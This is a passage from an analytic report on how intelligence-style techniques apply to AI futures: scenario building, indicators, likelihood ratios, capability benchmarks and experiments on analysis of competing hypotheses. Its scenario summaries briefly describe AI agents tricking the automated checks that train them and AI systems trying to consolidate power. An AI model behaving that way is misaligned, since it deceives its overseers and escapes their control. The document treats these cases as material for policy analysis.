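| Useful agents | AI reliably plans and performs common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | AI reliably shares its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work |
| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
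| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| American–Chinese race | Both governments have started huge projects to gain a decisive advantage |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits |

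Nine switches allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers cite morphological analysis as their method for removing or merging combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, in scenarios without automated research, they considered unsolved alignment less important and an American–Chinese race unrealistic. In scenarios without a safety agreement, they thought a clear front-runner was incompatible with a narrow American lead. They also left out scenarios in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more for policy.

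Applied strictly, these four rules leave 210 of the original 512 combinations. Automated research is on in 168 of those 210, or 80 percent, compared with half of the original set. A few reasonable-looking rules can therefore change the mix of futures before anyone writes a story. The 80 percent is a share of combinations, not the researchers' estimate of how likely fast progress is.

Two of the rules are questionable. If a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone, it would be a clear front-runner, and the best American developer, being behind, would be less than a year ahead of it. Both switches would be on, so one rule would remove this future. If "less than a year ahead" means that the Americans must be in the lead, the future survives, but with the same settings as a large American lead. Either way, the nine switches cannot represent Chinese dominance separately, although RAND's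 team considered it important enough for a scenario. The other rule, about races, is doubtful because governments may act on what they expect from AI, which is how the conflict in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins.

On–off switches also don't show how close a driver is to changing. The research switch would be off at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, just as it would be if AI had made no difference.

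The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 experts from universities, governments and civil society. They excluded people working directly in industry, to avoid commercial influence. Several of the experts had their own scenario projects, among them Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The draft of the Arms Race scenario assumed that rivalry would lead to open conflict, but reviewers argued that countries might act more cautiously, so the researchers added an ending with a long rivalry and no war.

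The Centre simplifies this for readers to two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing actors develop it. Progress is gradual in two of the core scenarios. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the automated checks that should be training them. The leading company makes one last, enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but cheap, modest AI becomes part of everyday life. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, hackers get around that model's safeguards, and smaller companies and local governments suffer a wave of attacks.

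In the "Big AI" scenario, five American companies sell agents that can work for hours but need supervision. The American government restricts powerful open models. In one ending, Europe builds competitive models. In the other, it depends on the American companies, which start suspending services there during a dispute over regulation. The practice agency's analytic line fits this scenario well.

In the other three scenarios, AI accelerates its own development. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after an alarming incident, which leads either to a worldwide licensing system or to a pause that falters as trust breaks down. "Arms Race" can end in a war in which China invades Taiwan, or in the long rivalry that the reviewers suggested. In one ending of "Take-off", AI systems try to consolidate power. In the other, which the researchers added after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released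 strong open models, development is spread among more countries.

The Centre decided against giving each scenario a likelihood because it wanted policymakers to think about every path, not only the most probable. Readers can still get a hint of the likelihoods by comparing the Centre's figures with outside forecasts. For each scenario, the researchers estimated AI's yearly score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills on which 1 equals a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was 1.21, exactly the Centre's figure for Take-off, its most extreme scenario, and close to its figures for the other fast scenarios. This is only one test over one year, but policymakers might have read Take-off differently if the main text had mentioned the match.

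The Centre concludes that AI may speed up its own progress, that current safeguards may not keep up, that power could become very concentrated, and that open models require stronger defences. It also concludes that futures without disruption are "unlikely". The scenarios cannot support that judgment, because the researchers chose them partly to provoke thought, and a calm future would have served that purpose poorly. The Centre's better argument is that today's AI would already change work and culture if more people used it.

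### Starting the day after

Other projects examine what could follow from AGI without judging whether or when it will emerge, as a what-if analysis does. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, takes this approach to competition between the United States and China.

RAND's "Day After AGI" simulations also start from the premise that a development has already happened. Participants play members of the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on security. Unlike what-if analysts, they must decide what the government should do next, so the exercises test the government's response more than the analysts' expectations.

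*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

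They all had the same scenario, so much of their disagreement was about what "AGI" meant. An agency could avoid some of this by defining the event precisely before anyone gives advice, which is the first step of high-impact/low-probability analysis. If advisers are told only that "a company has AGI", each will imagine a different machine. If they were told that "a company has a system that can do all of its research staff's work, and no rival will have one for at least six months" (an invented example), they would know what has happened and how long they have to respond.

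## Can indicators show which AI future is arriving?

Analysts who define an event precisely also know what to watch for. Alternative futures analysis, what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis, as described in the CIA's handbook, all produce a list of indicators. Indicators connect an imagined future to evidence, but analysts often neglect them. Many of the scenario papers in a sample RAND reviewed had no concrete indicators.

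### What makes an indicator useful

Pherson Associates (2012), the training company of Heuer's co-author Randolph Pherson, teaches that a good indicator is observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Analysts must be able to collect it, it must measure what they think it measures, and two people looking at the same events should agree on whether it has appeared. A vague indicator like "Washington is getting nervous about AI" is not useful until someone specifies what nervous officials would do, such as requiring companies to get approval for large training runs.

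Analysts should list indicators in advance because almost any event can seem to fit a favourite story afterwards. An agreed list can also make arguments less personal, according to *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of the technique. Colleagues who disagree about the future can still agree on what would count as evidence. The summary recommends a separate list for each scenario, with signs that it is happening and signs that it isn't.

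An indicator can meet all these conditions and still be useless if analysts would expect to see it in every future. Heuer compared such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The standard way to measure how well an indicator separates two futures, A and B, is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the indicator in A) / (chance of seeing it in B)

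posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. Prior odds are the analyst's odds before checking the indicator, and posterior odds are those afterwards. This table starts from even odds and assumes that A and B are the only possibilities.

| Chance of indicator in A | Chance in B | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A if it appears | Probability of A if it doesn't |
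|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |

An indicator with a 0.6 chance of appearing in one future and a 0.5 chance in the other hardly changes the estimate, while one with chances of 0.6 and 0.1 changes it a lot. The last row describes an event that analysts expect in both futures, such as another rise in AI test scores. They would learn almost nothing from seeing it, but its absence would be informative. Analysts therefore need to set a deadline for each indicator, or they can never count it as absent.

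The result also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who gives A only a 10 percent chance has prior odds of 1 to 9, so an indicator with a ratio of 6 raises the estimate to 40 percent, not the 86 percent it would reach from even odds. Several weak indicators can together provide strong evidence, but analysts can multiply their ratios only if the indicators are independent within each future. Three independent indicators with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 8. If a single drop in chip prices caused all three, the combined ratio could be little more than 2.

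### Discarding indicators that fit every scenario

Analysts rarely have good figures for these chances, so Heuer and Pherson's handbook describes a way to validate indicators using verbal ratings. Analysts put the scenarios across the top of a matrix and the indicators down the side, then rate how likely each indicator is in each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". An indicator scores well if it is likely in the scenario it came from and unlikely in the others. The analysts discard indicators they would expect in every scenario, then check that each scenario still has enough left.

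Here is the procedure applied to the four worlds of the practice question, with invented indicators and ratings.

| Indicator | Few companies | Open market | Two superpowers | Many states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a benchmark record | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
| American officials must approve large training runs | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
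| A developer outside the top ten matches the best model within three months | Unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Likely |
| Four governments besides the American and Chinese ones take over laboratories | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely |

The analysts would discard the benchmark record because AI keeps improving in all four worlds, so a new record wouldn't help tell them apart. If the group added a world in which AI stopped improving, two years without a record would be good evidence for it. The approval rule alone doesn't separate "Two superpowers" from "Many states", but it can when combined with the takeovers.

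None of the remaining indicators is likely to appear in the "Few companies" future, so the analysts would recognise it only by the absence of signs of the other futures. "Few companies" is also the agency's own analytic line, so a year without any indicators would seem to confirm what the agency already believed, even if the analysts had missed something. They should add an indicator that is likely to appear in this future, such as the three largest owners of computing power increasing their share.

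The procedure depends on ratings from people who may also have written the stories. It can expose a useless indicator, but it can't show that the ratings are right.

### Epoch's index and the November record

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that outsiders can use as an indicator. The index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the scores of 13 reasoning models, each of which set a record when it came out. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 168 on 12 November. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new record-setting model on that date is about 164.5 to 174.

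On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend and that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

A likelihood ratio roughly measures how strongly one such point favors one future over another. Suppose the old trend continues in one future, while in the other the pace doubled on 9 June, the release date of the last model in Epoch's fit. The doubled pace would bring the trend line to about 174 by 9 November. A score of at least 174 would have about a 50 percent chance in the faster future and about a 5 percent chance in the other, a ratio of about 10.

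That figure is too high, because nobody had named 174 as a cut-off in advance. A fairer comparison is how likely a score close to 174 was under each future. If scores scatter around both lines in a similar bell curve, the ratio is only about 4, which would raise an estimate from 50 to 80 percent. Even this overstates the evidence for acceleration, because a doubling happens to predict almost exactly the score that Fable 5.2 got, and a much smaller or larger speed-up would have fitted worse.

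The conclusion also depends partly on when an analyst checks the index, because records arrive in jumps. No model in Epoch's September data had beaten the record of 162.5 from 9 June, although the line had risen to 165, so an analyst who checked on 1 September might have suspected a slowdown.

The scores also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by 11 November Epoch listed it at 169. That three-point change is half the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend. Epoch had just adopted a new scoring method, but reported that it moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

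A combined index can hide the ability that matters most. According to Lee, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An analyst who wants to know whether AI can speed up AI research should probably give the software score more weight.

### Google's two answers

Developers can see much more directly than outsiders whether AI is speeding up their research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

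On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different answer. He described recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited self-improvement for both the models' quality and the faster schedule, but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

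Both statements could be true. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing a model, and a large gain in one part may have little effect on the total. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model. If AI makes coding twice as fast, development takes 90 percent as long as before. Even if coding took no time, development would still take 80 percent as long, because experiments, training runs and decisions would be no faster. AI could also be a major factor in recent gains without raising the pace, if developers would otherwise have slowed down as improvements became harder to find. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview.

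The company also had different reasons to make each statement. People read a safety report partly to learn whether a model needs stronger safeguards, which cost money and can delay a release, so the company had a reason to report little acceleration. An interview about rapid progress can attract customers, investors and staff. These incentives don't show that either statement is misleading, but they should bring both likelihood ratios closer to 1, because a developer might say the same thing in either future. A safety report that found a large acceleration would have been stronger evidence, because the company would have had less to gain from reporting it.

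Suppose an analyst thinks the report's finding had a 40 percent chance of appearing if AI was greatly speeding up Google's research, and a 90 percent chance if it wasn't. For Kavukcuoglu's remark, the chances are 80 and 60 percent. These figures are invented. The likelihood ratios are 0.44 and 1.33, so together they lower an estimate of 50 percent to about 37 percent. An analyst who read only the interview would have raised the estimate to about 57 percent.

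People also disagree about what would count as evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers see AI's growing role at leading companies as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. More news of that growing role won't settle the disagreement, because both groups expect AI to write more code. They would need to name something they predict differently, such as whether a laboratory could keep up its pace of progress with half its researchers.

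### Tests that stop being informative

An indicator for December 2031 has to stay useful for five years, but few AI tests last that long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 scored 94 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Anthropic considers the test saturated. A modestly better model and a vastly better one could both score 97 percent, so that score would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

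Analysts can move to a harder test. Mowshowitz also reports results on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics, on which successive Anthropic models scored 34, 43 and 55 percent. But scores on a new test can't be directly compared with scores on the old one, so Epoch combines many tests in its index. Any weakness those tests share still affects the index.

One shared weakness is that benchmarks usually contain tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. It tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the standards Epoch expects of human work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)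 found that none of the six models it tested, including the top two on the Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

Tests like these are closer to the AGI definitions that refer to paid work, and developers will find it harder to prepare models for them. But they cover one small organisation and take more effort to grade. An agency could build a similar set from its own analysts' work and keep the tasks secret.

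### Models the public cannot use

Even a perfect test can measure only the models that testers can access. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's new model had matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, at a time when only selected users had access to the model. Analysts who counted only public models would have underestimated Google at that point. Artificial Analysis was able to publish a score for this model, but no outsider can do that for a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

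Safeguards can cause a similar gap. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 percent on the Program Bench benchmark, but the filters on Fable 5 block those tasks. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would measure the filters rather than the model's ability.

If one company had secretly moved far ahead, its public models might still look ordinary. The absence of a surprising score would then be nearly as likely in that future as in one where the companies are level, so analysts could infer little from it. They would learn more from things that are harder to hide, such as electricity use and chip purchases.

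### Thresholds that developers have proposed

Some of the most specific published warning signs come from developers' safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for AI that does AI research. A system that could replace AI researchers might soon lead to AGI, although these are not thresholds for AGI itself.

| Policy | Threshold |
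|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, lower level | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
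| Anthropic, higher level | AI can cause about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year |

OpenAI describes the superhuman scientist as a leading indicator and the faster generations as a lagging one. The lagging indicator is easier to verify but could come too late to give much warning. If each generation took four weeks, which is OpenAI's example, a developer that waited three months to be sure would already have produced about three more.

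A threshold for the speed of AI progress also needs a way to identify what caused any acceleration. On Epoch's index, progress rose from 6 points a year for earlier models to 14 for reasoning models, so by this measure the pace more than doubled before anyone could credit AI systems doing research. Anthropic measures progress differently, by the effective computing power behind the best model, but it would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips or a new human idea.

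Uncertain measurements make any cut-off harder to apply. For example, METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The low end would be well short of a doubling, while the high end would just meet the Centre for Future Generations' threefold test for automated research. Instead of waiting for one number to reach a cut-off, an agency could report the whole range and say in advance what it would do at each level.

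Most of these thresholds depend on staff productivity and internal models, so outsiders can't check them without the developer's help. Agencies could ask for regular access to the underlying measurements, collected the same way each time. A developer would then have less freedom to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

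## Do structured techniques reduce bias when they are tested?

Intelligence agencies have hardly tested the structured techniques they teach. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists at American agencies in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques improved their work. The evidence consists mainly of one review of finished papers and a series of small experiments. Nearly all the experiments are about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is not one of the four futures techniques.

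### RAND's review of finished papers

For RAND's 2016 pilot study, Artner and colleagues read three sets of agency papers and noted which papers used a structured technique. One set came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all American intelligence agencies.

| Papers | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, indicators, debate between two teams |
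| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), what-if, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

That makes 18 papers out of 63, or 29 percent. The what-if paper came from an exercise involving several agencies. The analysts assumed that a harmful event had happened and described what could have triggered it, who might have been responsible and what methods they might have used. As the CIA's procedure recommends, the analysts didn't estimate how likely the event was.

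Analysts who didn't use a structured technique usually gave a single forecast in which current trends continued. Those who used one considered more outcomes and tended to separate their assumptions from their conclusions more clearly. But in most of the scenario papers in the mixed set, the analysts didn't explain how they had made the scenarios, so readers couldn't tell whether they came from a structured workshop or one author's intuition.

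The review cannot show that the techniques caused the wider range of outcomes. A scenario paper contains several outcomes by definition, so part of the result was guaranteed. Analysts also choose when to use a technique, and all the papers that used one dealt mainly with mysteries, where describing several outcomes makes more sense than for a factual puzzle. Analysts who like considering alternatives may also be more willing to use the techniques, and might have considered more outcomes without them. The reviewers didn't check whether the forecasts came true.

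Analysts who use structured techniques may be a self-selected group. For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency. A third said they never used the techniques, and analysts who had training or thought the techniques valuable were more likely to use them. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, although nearly everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts considered the techniques too slow.

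### Early experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection if researchers randomly assign who uses the technique. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results. In a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, analysts at regional military intelligence centres took part in two controlled experiments. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved their accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

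In 2004, the research organisation MITRE tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Participants received evidence in stages, with later evidence supporting a hypothesis that earlier evidence had counted against. The researchers measured bias by how closely people's ratings of new evidence followed their confidence in their first hypothesis. ACH reduced this bias in people with no background in intelligence but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. ACH didn't seem to make participants more willing to change their minds.

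Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the experiment had only 24 participants in four groups, about six per group, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result. Some members of the comparison groups also knew ACH already and may have used it. Other early experiments had similar problems. In one, nine groups of three students all used ACH, so nobody could tell how they would have done without it.

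### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report a better test in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups of 25. The analysts averaged about 14 months of experience. One group had half a day of ACH training and then had to use the technique. Analysts in the other group worked however they liked and got the training afterwards.

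Everyone had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using the same invented case. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate), how common 12 traits (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. The story included a truth serum so that nobody had to worry about lies.

The problem contained all the numbers the researchers needed to calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They treated the traits as independent within each tribe.

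| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well the man's traits fit each tribe. They fit Acanda about as well as Conda, but Conda is the right answer because it has six times as many members. ACH has no step for taking a tribe's size into account. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users considered the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 people who didn't use ACH.

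The researchers then coded the analysts' written work. Some totals are below 25 because not everyone's notes were clear enough to judge.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each trait distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
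| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH users did some of the things the technique is supposed to encourage, but they were hardly more likely to get the right answer. Their success rate was 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for people who didn't use ACH and 25 percent for random guessing. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a useful one.

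Fourteen of the untrained analysts drew a matrix much like ACH's without being told to, so the experiment also did not compare structure with pure intuition. Only five of the trained analysts followed ACH's rule for combining evidence. Most of the trained analysts also counted the supporting evidence, which was probably sensible, since ignoring it throws away information. The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it after half a day of training.

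### Correcting the answers afterwards

The same 50 analysts also gave the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. He had to belong to exactly one, so the four figures should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 154 percent in the untrained group and 177 percent in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points.

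ACH users were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Yet the ACH users who rated the traits well weren't noticeably more accurate about the tribes, apparently because they combined the evidence badly.

The researchers next tried correcting the probabilities by formula. If an analyst gives four possibilities 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120. Subtracting 5 from each is the smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100, and gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. Across all 50 analysts, such corrections reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the whole group's corrected answers reduced it further to 9, and averaging three analysts' answers gave most of that further improvement.

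Part of the improvement is mechanical, since the same correction reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts must have had some relevant knowledge to combine.

An agency could also do this with scenarios. Suppose an analyst gives the four worlds of the first matrix probabilities of 70, 30, 15 and 10 percent. These add up to 125 percent, so the agency would divide each by 1.25 to get 56, 24, 12 and 8 percent. However, this correction assumes that one of the four worlds must come about. The matrix has no cell for AI systems that nobody controls, so making the total 100 percent would give that possibility a probability of zero.

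### A test with vaguer evidence

Intelligence analysts rarely have exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates recruited online six invented criminal cases with vaguer evidence. Some of it used words such as "likely", and some came from informants of doubtful reliability. Each participant first translated these terms into numbers, and the researchers later checked whether the participant's conclusions fitted those numbers. This measures coherence, meaning whether someone's judgments are consistent with one another, not whether they are true.

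ACH users did no better than people without a technique on any of the comparisons. They also tended to misread evidence that favoured neither side. For example, when a report gave a 50 percent chance that a suspect belonged to a gang, they tended to count it as evidence that the suspect did.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment with people playing the role of analysts, who judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgments were less coherent afterwards and no more accurate than those of a comparison group. The participants also treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence.

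In another experiment from 2019, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Her result is valuable because it is independent of David Mandel, who took part in most of the other recent experiments. Researchers who share a view of a technique may design similar tests, so more work by independent groups would help.

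### Coulthart's more favourable review

Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. None of these is a futures technique, although analysts often brainstorm when they make scenarios.

His more detailed findings were less favourable to the usual procedures. Weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, the main idea behind ACH. Working face to face made groups less creative, while conflict tended to improve their analysis. An experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed the findings about evidence and creativity. The creativity finding supports the Defense Intelligence Agency's advice to write down ideas before a group discussion.

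Coulthart published a version of the review in 2017, before the experiment with the 50 British analysts and the one with 227 graduates, so its support for ACH needs updating. The evidence on devil's advocacy is also disputed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique didn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred.

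### Opposite biases and random inconsistency

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticised how agencies think about bias in general. One of their objections is that most biases have an opposite. A technique that makes analysts less confident helps those who are overconfident and harms those who aren't confident enough.

Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. Suppose that events they give a 70 percent chance happen 85 percent of the time (invented figures). A training course on overconfidence might persuade them to say 60 percent instead, increasing their error from 15 points to 25.

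An agency that keeps records of its forecasts could correct them in the right direction. One common formula is

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the analyst's probability. Past results determine the value of a. If a is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent, and if it is below 1, it pulls them towards 50. With a = 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. Mandel and Barnes greatly reduced the Canadian analysts' underconfidence with a simple correction of this kind. Without past results, nobody would know whether a should be above or below 1, and there are none for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

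Chang and his co-authors also object that agencies neglect random inconsistency, or noise. Two analysts may judge the same evidence differently, as may one analyst on different days. Breaking a judgment into many small steps creates more opportunities for this variation. For a problem with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, ACH requires 48 ratings of consistency, but its instructions don't define "consistent" precisely.

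In an invented example, three analysts want to know whether a developer's secret model is a disappointment or a success. They agree that four reports count mildly against disappointment and that three count more strongly against success. The usual scoring gives 1 point for inconsistent evidence and 2 for highly inconsistent evidence, but the analysts differ in how readily they give 2 points.

| Analyst | Points against "disappointment" | Points against "success" | Favoured hypothesis |
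|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 2 readily | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Disappointment |
| Uses 2 once | 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Neither |
| Never uses 2 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Success |

They agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions. The British experiment suggests that inconsistent scoring is a real problem, since only one of the 25 ACH users scored the evidence consistently. Averaging several analysts' judgments reduces noise, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

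### What defenders say

Heuer and Pherson defend the techniques by appealing to face validity, as Artner and colleagues explain. They argue that if a technique addresses a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed, it is reasonable to believe that it works. In a 2010 email to other intelligence educators, Heuer asked whether anyone really needed an experiment to confirm that starting with several hypotheses leads to better analysis than starting with one. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't replicate exactly how agencies use ACH.

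Face validity is a weak reason to keep using a technique after disappointing tests, though it is a good reason to try one. Heuer's own work is about how people keep trusting an idea because it seems obviously right. The British analysts considered how informative the evidence was, as ACH intends, but still combined it badly.

Another defence is that the techniques are valuable even if they don't make analysts more accurate. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they force analysts to set out their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine other explanations systematically. A supervisor can find a mistake more easily in a written matrix than in reasoning that an analyst hasn't written down.

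The British experiment partly supports this. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that didn't match their own working, and the researchers could tell because the working was on paper. But a policymaker who assumed that the matrix explained the conclusion, without checking it, would have been wrong in those nine cases.

Defenders also consider the experiments unrealistic. Most of the experiments tested individuals, whereas agencies want groups to use the techniques. The British analysts also had neat numbers and no deception to deal with. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is plausible for combining evidence, but some benefits of ACH might appear only in harder problems. For example, a matrix could stop analysts from forgetting something important when they have hundreds of documents.

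The British experiment also supplied all four hypotheses. Every untrained analyst identified all of them, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. That may be the most valuable use of a structured technique for questions about the future.

### Language models using the techniques

Researchers can test language models on far more cases than they could give to busy analysts. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from the original documents, so each model saw only the facts and had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

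Each model did this once directly and once with access to 12 structured techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming. It could choose which techniques to use and in what order. Another model then compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs and judged which was better, and the researchers turned these judgments into ratings.

The techniques affected models very differently. Kimi K2.5, the lowest-rated model without them, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the highest-rated, lost nearly 60. If these ratings work like chess ratings, as the models' win rates suggest, Kimi with the techniques would beat Kimi without them about 62 percent of the time, while Claude with them would beat Claude without them only about 41 percent of the time. But weak models didn't generally benefit more than strong ones. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the techniques sometimes narrowed the set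 of candidate hypotheses, although they are meant to widen it.

The judging model's rankings agreed closely with those of human experts, so the ratings probably reflect something people value. However, the researchers measured neither accuracy nor bias, and a well-argued hypothesis can still be false. Newer models may also use the techniques better or need them less.

A language model can also help a human analyst instead of doing the exercise itself. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments, and a language model extracts arguments from a collection of documents so that the analyst can see what supports or undermines each judgment. The developers evaluated the tool with example tasks and expert feedback, which can show whether analysts find it convenient but not whether it improves their judgments.

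### From ACH to the futures techniques

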